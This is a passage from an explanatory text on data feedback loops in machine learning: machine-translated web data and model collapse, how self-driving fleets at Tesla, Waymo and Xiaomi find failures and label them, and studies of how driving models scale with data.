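Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) estimated the scale of the problem in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, using 6.4 billion web sentences in 90 languages. They grouped sentences that were translations of one another, and 57.1% of the sentences belonged to groups covering three or more languages. The collection contained only sentences with at least one translation, so this figure is not a share of the whole web. Just 9.4% of the English sentences in the underlying crawl had a translation.

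Thompson and colleagues used low translation quality as evidence of machine translation. On an automatic quality scale, translations between two languages averaged 74.5, and those from groups of eight or more languages averaged 68.3. The widely translated material was also shorter and more predictable, and much of it came from low-quality English articles, such as one with six tips for new boat owners. The inference is indirect, and the tool that matched the sentences was biased towards machine translations. But the inference is consistent with another team's experience. Their simple rules for removing the output of translation plug-ins discarded most of the parallel text they had collected in smaller languages.

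The web pages date from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots became popular. In the ten languages with the least data, the average sentence appeared in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. Machine output is therefore most common in the languages with the least human text, and a lack of data was already the main weakness of neural translation.

### Model collapse

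*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studied an extreme version of this loop, in which each model trains on the previous model's output. Rare cases disappear first, and later models produce an increasingly narrow range of outputs, which the paper calls model collapse.

Sampling alone can make a rare phrasing disappear when models train on other models' output. Suppose a phrasing appears in one of every 1,000 human sentences, and each new model trains on 1,000 sentences from its predecessor. The chance that the first sample lacks the phrasing is 0.999^1000, or 37%, and once it is missing, no later model can learn it. The phrasing would have an 84% chance of vanishing within ten rounds even if every model reproduced the frequencies in its training data perfectly, and real models also add their own errors.

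Keeping human data prevents much of the damage, because the rare phrasing then stays in every training set. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each round, a language model's performance declined only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the old data each round and adding new data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data increased the error by the same amount every round, while adding to it kept the error within about 1.64 times its initial value.

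The web is closer to accumulation, since old human translations mostly stay online. Machine output can also be good training data when it comes from a system with information the new model lacks, as eBay's product titles did. The risk is greatest for languages such as Tagalog, for which engineers may have little human text to keep and no reliable way to identify it. Thompson and colleagues suggest filtering out sentences that appear in many languages, which would remove much of the machine output but also some human translations of widely translated texts.

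## How does a fleet of cars produce training data?

In speech recognition and translation, the most useful feedback came from people who supplied the right answer, such as a translator correcting a sentence. Drivers rarely do this. A driver who grabs the wheel corrects the car's path but not its perception of the scene, and no one in the car notices most perception errors. Companies with fleets therefore use software to find failures, and increasingly to label them.

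Tesla, Waymo and the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi have each described such a loop, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists others at Aurora, Momenta and Rivian. What follows relies mostly on the companies' own accounts, which outsiders can't check against the logs. The accounts also serve as publicity. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) presents one of Waymo's descriptions as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets.

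### Deciding what to upload

Elluswamy (2026), the head of Tesla's AI team, estimates in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that the company's cars can produce 500 years of driving data every day. Most of it is uneventful, and uploading it all would be impractical. Tesla's 2021 training set of one million ten-second clips took up 1.5 petabytes, or 1.5 million gigabytes. At that rate, one day of the fleet's driving would need about 1,600 times as much storage.

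Each car therefore runs triggers, which are rules that decide during the drive whether a recording is worth sending. Common triggers include:

- the driver taking over from the automated system
- hard braking
- two sensors or two models disagreeing, as when radar reports a vehicle that the camera network does not
- low confidence in the model's own output

In The Gradient, Gao recommends comparing a detector that processes each frame separately with a tracker that follows objects over time. If a cyclist disappears from the detector's output for one frame and then returns, the detector has probably made a mistake.

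Some triggers look for a kind of scene instead of an error. Tesla runs small neural networks that search for particular scenarios, and Elluswamy gives school buses and crossing fire engines as examples worth collecting. The resulting clips are targeted data, meaning data gathered for a known weakness rather than at random.

A trigger also has to be precise. If it fired needlessly once in every 100 hours of driving, a fleet producing 500 years of data a day would still send about 44,000 useless clips daily.

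### Shadow mode and Tesla's seven rounds

In 2021 Tesla was switching from a system that combined cameras and radar to one that used only cameras. The new network had to work out the distance and speed of other vehicles from video. *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (TechTalks, 2021) reports how Karpathy described the process at a conference that June.

Engineers first installed the new network on customers' cars in shadow mode, in which a model processes live sensor readings but does not control the car. Software compared the new network's output with the older network's output, the radar readings and the driver's behaviour. If the new network classified the road as clear while the radar detected a stopped vehicle and the driver braked, the car could save that clip without exposing anyone to the new network's mistake.

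Shadow mode is an open-loop test, because the model's output never changes what happens next. This matters little for perception, since a parked lorry stays where it is whether or not the network detects it. It matters more for planning, because if a planner would have drifted slightly left, the recording doesn't show the view from there or how other drivers would have reacted. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, warns that a model can do very well in open-loop tests and still drive badly.

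Tesla's engineers spent four months developing the triggers. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* reports that they wrote all 221 by hand. Some triggers detected inconsistencies between cameras, or between a camera and the radar. Others detected situations such as entering a tunnel or following a car with something on its roof. When an audience member asked whether software could create the triggers, Karpathy was doubtful, because a person has to guess that tunnels will be difficult.

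Each round of the loop had six steps:

1. Engineers install the current model in shadow mode.
2. They study its predictions.
3. They adjust the triggers to collect more of the cases that matter.
4. They turn wrong predictions into tests for later versions.
5. They add similar examples to the training data.
6. They retrain the model.

Tesla completed seven rounds, which produced a million clips containing 6 billion objects, each labelled with its distance and speed. According to NVIDIA, whose chips Tesla used for training, the clips run at 36 frames a second. The clips total about 2,800 hours of video, an amount the 2026 fleet can record in about a minute.

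Karpathy said that the camera network had become a hundred times better than the radar, which had begun to "contribute noise". Neither TechTalks nor Dynamically Typed gives an error rate for any round, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the seven rounds and how much from better networks. Dropping radar also meant that the loop lost the triggers that compare radar with the cameras.

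### Which clips deserve a label?

Even after triggers have filtered the recordings, a fleet can send in more than people can label. In active learning, the model helps choose which unlabelled examples people should label next. A related method, hard-example mining, searches for examples the model gets wrong and trains on them more heavily. Triggers do much the same job, but they run in the car before it uploads the recording. They can also use evidence from outside the model, such as the driver braking.

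Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, describe a system that NVIDIA built for driving. Six separately trained detectors examine each image. At each position, detector *e* gives a probability $p_e$ that, say, a pedestrian is there. The system then measures how much the detectors disagree:

$$\text{disagreement}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{e=1}^{6}H(p_e)$$

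$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the six probabilities. *H* measures uncertainty, from 0 when a detector gives a probability of 0% or 100% to 1 when it gives 50%. If three detectors give 90% and three give 10%, the disagreement is 0.53. If all six give 50%, the disagreement is 0 because the probabilities are the same, even though each detector is uncertain about the image.

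Starting with 100,000 labelled images, Haussmann and colleagues used several rules to choose 200,000 more. The detection scores below are out of 100.

| How the system chose images | Detection score | Objects to label |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 73.4 | 3.7 million |
| Most disagreement at any one position | 75.3 | 4.8 million |
| Most uncertainty on average across the image | 73.5 | 6.8 million |
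| Most total uncertainty about detected objects | 75.7 | 7.1 million |

Choosing images by disagreement improved the score by about two points, but those images contained 29% more objects, so labelling them would cost more. The extra labels alone probably don't explain the gain, because the third rule selected images with even more objects and did no better than random choice.

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a system that picks the hardest images may pick the same difficult second many times. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 new images, random images gave 69.7, the highest-scoring images gave 70.4, and high-scoring images that also had to differ from one another gave 71.2. *Active Learning for Deep Detection Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar problem in pedestrian detection, where selecting too many frames at once worked much like sampling them uniformly.

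### Labelling with hindsight

A network in a car has to interpret each moment immediately, using a small computer. A labelling system in a data centre can be much larger, and it can also use later frames from the recording. Suppose a dark shape 80 metres ahead could be a pedestrian or a signpost. Four seconds later, the car is close enough for its cameras to show a pedestrian. The labelling system can then label the shape as a pedestrian in the earlier frames too, and the car's network can train to recognise it from those earlier frames alone.

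Tesla used this method for its million clips, along with radar readings and human checks. Karpathy did not say how much work the checks took. CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines An Unfathomable Amount Of Data* (2021) describes a later version that labelled clips of 45 seconds to a minute from customers' and engineers' cars.

Waymo published the details of its own system. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, worked with lidar recordings of about 20 seconds:

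1. A large detector marks the objects in every frame, using several successive lidar scans.
2. A tracker links the marks that belong to the same object.
3. The system gathers all the lidar points for that object and decides whether it is moving. For vehicles, this decision is right more than 99% of the time.
4. For a parked car, the system combines the points from every frame, which show the car from different sides, and fits a single box around them.
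5. For a moving object, it adjusts the box at each moment using the frames before and after.

Hindsight helped most with the exact position and size of objects. One leading detector designed to run in a car scored 70.5 out of 100 when its boxes had to overlap the correct ones by 70%, but 39.2 at 80%. Waymo's labelling system had its largest relative advantage under such strict requirements. On a selected set of recordings, its labels were as good as human labels.

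However, later frames can't help if the first detector misses an object, such as a pedestrian, throughout the recording. The tracker then has nothing to follow, so the object gets no label, and a network trained on that recording learns to treat it as background. Machine-translated web pages cause a similar problem, since a new translation system trained on them can learn an earlier system's mistakes.

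### Replaying old failures

Since 2021, Tesla has moved to a single network that turns camera images into steering and acceleration without first producing a separate list of objects. Engineers can still have it output objects and road edges when they need to investigate a failure. Tesla still collects data through triggers and by comparing what the network predicted with what happened.

The distance driven has also grown. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) reports that Tesla's driver-supervised system covered about 6 million miles in 2021 and 4.25 billion in 2025. Agent009's *Tesla Logs 10 Billion Miles Using Full Service Driving* reports that the cumulative total has since passed 10 billion, with about 29 million miles added each day by late April 2026. Elon Musk had said that safe driving without supervision would require roughly 10 billion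 miles. But miles are a poor measure of training data, because most of them produce no clip worth keeping.

To test new versions of its driving network, Tesla trained a second network to generate video. Given the recent camera images and a steering or pedal command, the second network produces the images that should come next. Engineers connect the two networks to run a closed-loop test, in which the driving network's commands affect the images it receives next.

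Elluswamy describes a car that was passing too close to a pedestrian walking a dog when the driver intervened. Tesla recreated the scene, and a newer network steered away from the pedestrian. Engineers can also alter a recording so that a vehicle cuts across the car's path.

The recreated scene was missing a stop sign. Elluswamy considers this unimportant because the pedestrian and the dog were still there. That is reasonable for a test of steering, but differences from the original scene matter more in a test of perception. If the generated pedestrian is clearer than the one in the original recording, a new network could pass the test without having become any better at detecting real pedestrians.

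### Waymo's critic

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver, so the company can't learn from driver takeovers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead describes a model called the Critic that detects poor driving. In Waymo's "outer learning loop", the Critic flags an event from the road, and Waymo generates better ways of handling it to use as training data. Waymo then tests the retrained system in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix, and releases it only after a safety review. A separate inner loop trains the system entirely in simulation, through rewards and penalties.

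According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation. Riders and local communities also report problems. Waymo argues that driving without a human driver reveals situations that human supervision might "unconsciously smooth over". This is plausible because once a safety driver takes over, the recording no longer shows what the car would have done, such as whether it would have braked in time.

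Waymo says that without a good critic, the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". But it builds the driving system, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model tends to mistake a person in a wheelchair for a pushchair, all three could inherit the mistake. Waymo has other safeguards, including human engineers and a separate system in the car that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Neither post gives figures for how often the Critic misses a problem, or how much any cycle of the loop reduced error.

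### Xiaomi's DriveFoundry

*DriveFoundry* (2026), a technical paper from Xiaomi's car division, tries to identify which part of a decision went wrong. For each scene, the system stores several possible manoeuvres and assesses each for safety, comfort, efficiency, compliance with the rules and whether it follows the route. If *Q* is the expected quality of a manoeuvre, the loss from choosing manoeuvre *a* divides into two parts:

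$$Q_{\text{best possible}}-Q_a=(Q_{\text{best possible}}-Q_{\text{best proposed}})+(Q_{\text{best proposed}}-Q_a)$$

Suppose the best possible manoeuvre is worth 10 points, the best one the model proposed is worth 9 and the one it chose is worth 4. The model lost one point by failing to propose the best manoeuvre and five by choosing badly among its proposals. Engineers should then focus on how the model ranks its proposals. The true values are unknown in practice, so Xiaomi estimates them using rules, simulation and human review.

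A vision-language model, which processes images and text, drafts the labels for each failure, and people correct them. The corrections go into the training data for both the driving model and the labelling model, so the labelling should improve too. Each round of training mixes the corrections with a sample of older data to help the driving model keep its existing abilities. Google's researchers also faced the problem of models losing abilities when they trained speech recognisers on users' corrections.

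Xiaomi also limits the model's input to information that was available at the time of the decision. The system stores later frames separately, as evidence of how the decision turned out. If the input included those frames, the model could learn to rely on information that a car on the road would not yet have.

The paper's main results compare Xiaomi's model with rival models and test its training and reasoning methods, but they don't isolate how much each round of failures and corrections added. On 1,000 hand-labelled moments from driving recordings, the model identified the key factors in a scene with 75.2% accuracy. Using such a model's labels without human correction would introduce many errors into the loop.

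### What a takeover leaves out

When someone changes "maj and dragons" to "imagine dragons", the correction shows which words were wrong and what they should have been. A takeover shows only that the driver wanted to do something else. The car may have missed a cyclist, or detected the cyclist and misjudged the gap. It may have been driving safely while a nervous driver lost patience, or the driver may have wanted a different lane.

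A detailed record of a takeover narrows down its possible causes. In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) had drivers in a virtual-reality simulator supervise a driving model in situations it had already handled badly. For each takeover, the researchers stored the preceding camera images, where the driver was looking, what the driver did and what the model had been doing. They then trained the model to prefer the driver's action to its own. The driver's gaze may hint at the cause of the error, but the training requires only a judgment of which action was better. It can therefore improve the model's driving without establishing whether the error was in perception or planning.

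The driver's action isn't always a good example to copy. A driver who takes over late may have to swerve, when the right response would have been to slow down gently three seconds earlier.

An engineer usually has to compare many failures to find the cause. Alavian, Cui and Wang (2022), in *Improving Machine Learning Models for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planning model at Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary, that caused many front collisions in testing. The engineers sorted thousands of scenes by the number of frames with a collision and noticed that many involved a vehicle ahead. They suspected that the training data had too few examples of stopping behind another car. When they added more of these examples, front collisions fell to a third of their previous level.

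### Errors that leave no trace

Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian who is waiting on the pavement and stays there. The car drives past, and the driver has no reason to brake or take over. The same failure could be fatal on another day, but nothing in the car's behaviour shows that the recording is worth uploading.

Woven Planet's engineers also studied missed pedestrians and found that their detector did worse on those who appeared small in the image. They could identify the misses because they had labelled recordings to compare with the detector's output, but a car on an ordinary drive has no such labels.

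Comparing two sensors reveals a missed object only when one of them detects it. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their failures are independent, lidar detects 99% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, and the disagreement can trigger an upload. But a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both. If 40% of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes lidar miss the pedestrian, comparing the two will reveal at most 60% of the camera's misses.

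Measures of uncertainty have the same weakness. If all six of NVIDIA's detectors give a pedestrian a probability of 1%, their disagreement is zero, as it would be for an empty road. Searching for low-confidence predictions misses confident mistakes, and a larger labelling model may make the same mistakes if it learned from similar data. The number of triggered clips can therefore fall from one version to the next even if silent failures have become more common.

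The most direct remedy is to have people label recordings chosen at random, whether or not a trigger fired. This is expensive when errors are rare. If a car overlooked a nearby pedestrian once every 1,000 hours, a random sample as long as Tesla's entire 2021 dataset would contain about three such errors.

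## Does more driving data make driving models err less?

How much each additional hour of driving improves a model depends partly on how researchers test it.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Open-loop tests, such as Tesla's shadow mode, don't let a model's output affect the drive. For planning models, researchers usually measure how far the proposed path is from the one the human driver took, using the average displacement error:

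$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the proposed position at time step *t*, $y_t$ is the recorded position, and *T* is the number of steps. After each answer, the test moves on to another recorded moment, so the model's mistakes never accumulate.

Mistakes can build up in a closed-loop test. Suppose a model steers one degree too far left at 72 km/h. In an open-loop test, its path is about a metre off after three seconds, but the next test case starts with the car back in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, a car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line after about two and a half seconds unless the model corrects its steering. A model trained only on good human driving has few examples of such corrections to learn from.

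Open-loop error also does not distinguish harmless differences from dangerous ones. A model can get a larger error for waiting a second longer than the driver at a junction than for following the driver closely but clipping a cyclist.

### Waymo's 84 models

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025) describes 84 models that Waymo trained on 447,000 hours of driving. The models received a description of five seconds of the scene, with the positions and speeds of road users, the road lines and the state of the traffic lights. They then predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

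Baniodeh and colleagues increased computing power, model size and data together. The loss fell as a power law in computing power, toward a constant that more computing didn't remove. The best use of each tenfold increase in computing power was to make the model about four times larger and train it on nearly three times as many examples. The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, so driving models seem to need a lot of data for their size. The researchers suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful.

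The researchers then briefly trained the models to follow a route and let them drive in 30-second simulated scenarios. Some other road users repeated recorded movements, and others reacted to the car. A scenario counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell roughly as a power law in computing power, again with an added constant.

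Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their range of computing power, a little over a hundredfold, is too narrow to establish a law for driving measures. They also don't know where the constant comes from. It could reflect real unpredictability in traffic, overlap between training examples, or details the perception system leaves out.

### Four million demonstrations

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several research institutions, trained one model design on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded demonstrations, about 30,000 hours in all. The model used camera images and lidar readings to propose a path for the next six seconds.

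In 1,300 open-loop tests, error fell as a power law of the amount of driving data, with an exponent of 0.188. At that rate, halving the error takes about 40 times as much data, and the study's full 400-fold increase in data would cut the error by about two thirds.

For closed-loop tests, the researchers built simulations of 100 recorded scenes and scored the model on safety, comfort, rule-following, efficiency and navigation. Efficiency and navigation improved steadily with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that, once a model roughly follows the human path, following it more closely rarely makes the car safer.

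### Why the two studies may disagree

Waymo scaled the model along with the data, whereas Zheng and colleagues used the same model design throughout. A model of fixed size eventually stops benefiting from more data, as Hestness and colleagues found in speech recognition. Waymo's models were also given a finished description of the scene as input, so they didn't have to learn to recognise a pedestrian in an image.

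The definitions of failure also differed. Two of Waymo's three conditions for failure measure how closely the model's progress matches a human driver's, which its training also rewards. The researchers did not report collisions separately, so the failure total could fall mainly because the models got better at matching human speed.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured improvement. If each tenfold increase in data halves a model's failure rate, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%, its safety score rises from 80 to 90, 95 and 97.5. The gains in the score shrink even though failures follow a perfect power law. Zheng and colleagues plotted their closed-loop scores on a linear scale and their open-loop errors on a logarithmic one, so a slowing score is weaker evidence against a power law than it looks.

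A hundred scenes are also too few to measure small improvements. If a model crashed in ten of them, its true crash rate on such scenes could plausibly be between 5% and 18%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their open-loop and closed-loop test conditions didn't fully match. Waymo's result is better evidence that scale can help in closed-loop driving, but it doesn't show that more data alone would help.

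### Earlier plateaus

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a simple camera-based model on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They kept the training and test areas separate. The last doubling of the data reduced the open-loop error three seconds ahead from 0.936 to 0.912 metres (2.6%).

From the fitted curve, the researchers estimated how many more hours further improvements would take:

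| Further reduction in error | Additional driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 hours |
| 3% | 29,000 hours |
| 5% | 273,000 hours |

The last figure is so large because the fitted curve levels off at a high error. According to the fit, more data could remove only about 7% of the error at 8,192 hours, and a 5% improvement would take most of that. Even these estimates may be optimistic, because a curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that the model would reach 0.912 metres with 4,793 hours, but it took 8,192.

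Much of that floor came from the model, however. A larger image network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less. The amount of data needed also varied with the manoeuvre. Performance improved faster for staying in lane, which made up 91.8% of the recordings, than for changing lanes, which made up 3%.

Naumann and colleagues found that the distance a car drove in a closed-loop simulator before leaving the road stopped increasing at about one kilometre, after 256 hours of training data. Making the planning part of the model larger didn't help. They tested only two highway scenarios with little traffic. Differences between simulated and real images may have contributed to the plateau, although training on altered images didn't help either.

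Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, found a similar plateau in a model that learned by imitating recorded drivers. Its results in a simulator levelled off near 20,000 scenes. At nine seconds each, that is only about 50 hours of driving, far too little to indicate a general limit.

Another model learned by driving in the simulator and receiving rewards and penalties (reinforcement learning). It collided much less often, using at most 10,000 scenes.

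Jeon and colleagues tested what the models had learned by training simple classifiers to predict the future positions of nearby vehicles from the models' internal numbers. Before a collision, the signal for the other vehicle became strong only in about the last second, too late to avoid the collision. This happened in both models, though the evidence for the second is weaker because it had so few collisions. Both models also left the road more often when the surrounding vehicles were removed, even though this should have made driving easier. They had apparently learned to rely on the presence of traffic, but this reliance weakened with more data.

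### Adding data where the model is weak

Zheng and colleagues also tested targeted data. They divided their recordings into 23 types of scenario and chose two that the model handled badly. They then added examples of each of these two types while keeping the total amount of training data the same.

| Scenario type | Examples in training | Open-loop error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes for a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 | |
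| | 7,218 | 0.711 | 9.7% |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 | 32.9% |
| Joining a main road from a side road | 643 | 0.786 | |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 | 16.9% |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 | 24.6% |

The researchers describe these steps as doubling and quadrupling the data, but the first step increased one type by 45% and the other by 131%. They also give the last reduction as 22.8%, although their error figures imply 24.6%.

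Adding about 17,000 lane-change demonstrations to the original 2 million demonstrations cut the error on lane changes by a third. If that error followed the study's overall power law, the same reduction from general data would take about eight times the original 2 million. But this was an open-loop test, so it doesn't establish that the car would drive more safely, and the study doesn't report whether other scenarios got worse.

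With more data, the model could also handle some scenarios it had never trained on. Zheng and colleagues left out all examples of steering around an obstacle on a highway. A model trained on 50,000 other demonstrations did poorly in that scenario, but one trained on 2 million did about as well as on similar scenarios, apparently by combining what it had learned about highway speeds and about slow manoeuvres around obstacles.

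Choosing which data to add becomes harder with many kinds of scenario and several measures of good driving. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, addressed this by fitting a separate curve to each group of recordings:

$$\text{gain}_i(n)=a_i\left(1-e^{-n/\tau_i}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of clips added from group *i*, $a_i$ is the most that group could add to the driving score, and $\tau_i$ sets how quickly the gain from each additional clip shrinks. The method estimates $a_i$ and $\tau_i$ from small trial runs, then adds one clip at a time from whichever group has the largest predicted next gain.

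Suppose clips from Boston could add 2 points with a $\tau$ of 200, and clips from Las Vegas could add 5 points with a $\tau$ of 1,000. The first Boston clip adds about 0.01 points, and the first Las Vegas clip adds half that. The method therefore takes about 140 Boston clips before it starts using Las Vegas clips as well.

With recordings grouped by city, the method needed 42% fewer clips to match the score from training on all the available data. It assumes that each group's contribution is independent of the others, which can't be exactly true if two cities have similar roads.

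### A flywheel built on simulated failures

In November 2026, Luo, Sheng and colleagues published *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, an unusually detailed record of a data feedback loop for driving. They worked with three existing driving models: AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, which build on vision-language models, and LAW, which uses a different design.

The failures came from a simulator instead of a fleet. The researchers took real recorded scenes and inserted a parked vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. A matching scene had the parked vehicle but no pedestrian, to detect models that braked everywhere. A rule-based expert driver supplied the correct path for each scene.

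The researchers sorted the scenes into four groups by how little time the car had to react. After each round of training, they measured how often the model failed in each group and created new scenes in proportion to those failure rates. If a model failed 60% of the time in the hardest group and 20% in each of the others, half of the next round's scenes would come from the hardest group. The first round added 500 new pedestrian scenes, and each later round added 400.

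The table shows how often the models' proposed paths avoided the pedestrian in open-loop tests on scenes held back from training.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26.1% | 39.6% | 51.9% | 54.4% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| ReCogDrive | 39.0% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| LAW | 96.7% | 78.6% | 78.5% | 79.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

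AutoVLA and ReCogDrive made most of their gains in the first two rounds. LAW started with a high score because it barely moved. Training made it drive, but also made it collide more often.

The researchers next let the models drive in the simulator, then gave them two rounds of closed-loop training. Each cell below shows the share of runs in which the car hit the pedestrian, followed by the share in which it got past safely. The remaining runs include those in which the car never got past the pedestrian.

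| Model | Start | After open-loop training | Closed-loop round 1 | Closed-loop round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 35.6% / 59.5% | 74.9% / 22.7% | 13.5% / 68.7% | 12.3% / 78.5% |
| ReCogDrive | 43.6% / 15.3% | 9.8% / 42.9% | 8.0% / 84.7% | 4.9% / 85.9% |
| LAW | 0% / 0% | 0% / 22.7% | 2.5% / 36.8% | 1.8% / 42.3% |

AutoVLA's open-loop score more than doubled over five rounds, but its collision rate in closed-loop driving also doubled, so a team relying on the open-loop test would have released the worst version. The training images came from the path of an expert who slowed down before reaching a parked vehicle. They didn't show what a model would face if it arrived faster, which may explain the rise in collisions. Closed-loop training then brought the collision rate well below where it had started.

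Luo and colleagues also tested whether choosing training scenes based on the model's failures helped. With the same amount of training, ReCogDrive reached 75.1% when they updated the mix of scenes after every round, 72.3% when they kept the mix based on the first round's failures, and 69.1% when they gave every group of scenes an equal share. Splitting the training into rounds without using the failures was no better than doing it all at once. These results are direct evidence that the feedback, and not just the extra data, lowered error.

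Removing the matching scenes without pedestrians raised ReCogDrive's score from 75.1% to 94.4%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. Even with those scenes included, the models mostly learned to slow down near parked vehicles, and their braking after the pedestrian appeared improved much less.

The researchers also put ReCogDrive in a real car on a test track with a pedestrian dummy. The original version passed safely in one of five trials, the version with open-loop training in four, and the version with closed-loop training in two. The simulator had ranked the closed-loop version above the open-loop one, but five trials are too few to tell which is better. The loop also worked only on dangers the researchers had anticipated.

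### Does more data improve perception?

Most of this evidence concerns forecasting and planning. Waymo's 84 models received perception outputs, so the study can't measure how data reduces missed pedestrians. It also can't measure how much a robotaxi's own driving adds, because all the training miles came from human drivers. The models at Li Auto and NVIDIA took in images, but the researchers scored only the paths the models proposed.

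Studies of 3D object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object, offer more direct evidence. Waymo's *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports detection scores out of 100 for one lidar-based detector trained on increasingly large shares of a public dataset.

| Share of training data | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 29.7 | 41.4 | 46.3 | 49.8 |
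| Pedestrians | 39.5 | 45.7 | 50.3 | 53.0 |

If we measure error as the shortfall from 100, ten times the data reduced it by 29% for vehicles and 22% for pedestrians. Those reductions correspond to exponents of about 0.15 and 0.11, lower than the one Zheng and colleagues found for driving paths. At those rates, halving the error would take over 100 times the data for vehicles and over 500 times for pedestrians. The detector was small, though, and a larger one might have gained more from more data.

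In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a far larger experiment at Waymo, with up to 50 million training examples and models of up to about 500 million parameters. The models combined lidar, radar and camera readings. Most of the labels came from an automatic system that used later sensor readings to label earlier ones, much like the system Qi and colleagues described.

For every model size, the detection loss fell each time the researchers added data, but by less each time. They did not find the clear power law seen in language models. They attribute this to the quality of the automatic labels and the repetitiveness of driving, since even separate drives contain much the same scenes. Both problems would also limit a fleet's data feedback loop.

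One comparison suggests how much label quality matters. A mid-sized model trained only on Waymo's small public dataset scored 66.8. Training it first on the 50 million examples raised this to 71.5, and adding a stage with 600,000 human-labelled drives raised it to 75.7. The human-labelled stage added nearly as much as the earlier one, with about 1% as many drives.

The largest model also did better on rare objects, making 25% fewer errors than the mid-sized one on a test of rare and hard cases. That gain came from a bigger model, and Li and colleagues give no comparable figure for more data.

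In smaller studies, too, the kind of data mattered more than the amount. In *AD-PT* (2023), ten times as much pretraining data raised a detector's score on Waymo's recordings from 68.3 to only 69.6. *Inconsistency-based Active Learning for LiDAR Object Detection* (2025) reports that selecting which lidar scans to label achieved the same performance as random selection with half as many labelled scans.

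Automatic labels can also work well when they come from the setting where the detector will operate. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) adapted detectors built for cars to a sensor on a bicycle, without human-labelled data from the new sensor. Scores rose by up to 23.4 points, with the largest gains for pedestrians and cyclists.

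Repeating old examples is a poor substitute for collecting new ones. *GA-EIRFS* (2026) trained a detector on the public KITTI dataset, repeating frames that contained rare kinds of object more often. The average score fell by 0.16 points for cyclists and rose by 0.69 for pedestrians, but neither change was consistent across three runs. The dataset had only 734 cyclists in 514 frames, so the detector mostly trained on the same few scenes again.

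## Why do rare cases slow the loop?

A detector learns little from training repeatedly on the same 734 cyclists. It needs examples of new cyclists, and the same is true of every other rare kind of case. Roads have a long tail of these, which means very many kinds that are each rare but together common enough to matter, such as a rider lying beside a fallen motorcycle or a truck hidden under the trees it carries. A data feedback loop can record a case only after a car encounters it, so rarer cases take longer to collect.

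### Learning each case once

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, calculated how much this wait slows learning in a deliberately simple system. The system memorises. It gets a case right if that case appeared in its training data, and wrong otherwise. Suppose case *i* makes up a share $p_i$ of everything the system meets. The chance that *n* training examples all lack it is $(1-p_i)^n$, and the chance that it comes up next is $p_i$. The expected error is the sum over all cases:

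$$\text{error}(n)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

If there were 1,000 equally common cases, error would fall to 37% after 1,000 examples and to about 0.005% after 10,000. Real frequencies are much less even. In English text, the most common word appears about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third, a pattern called Zipf's law. In a more general version of the law, the case of rank *i* has a share proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, and the tail is heavier when β is closer to 1.

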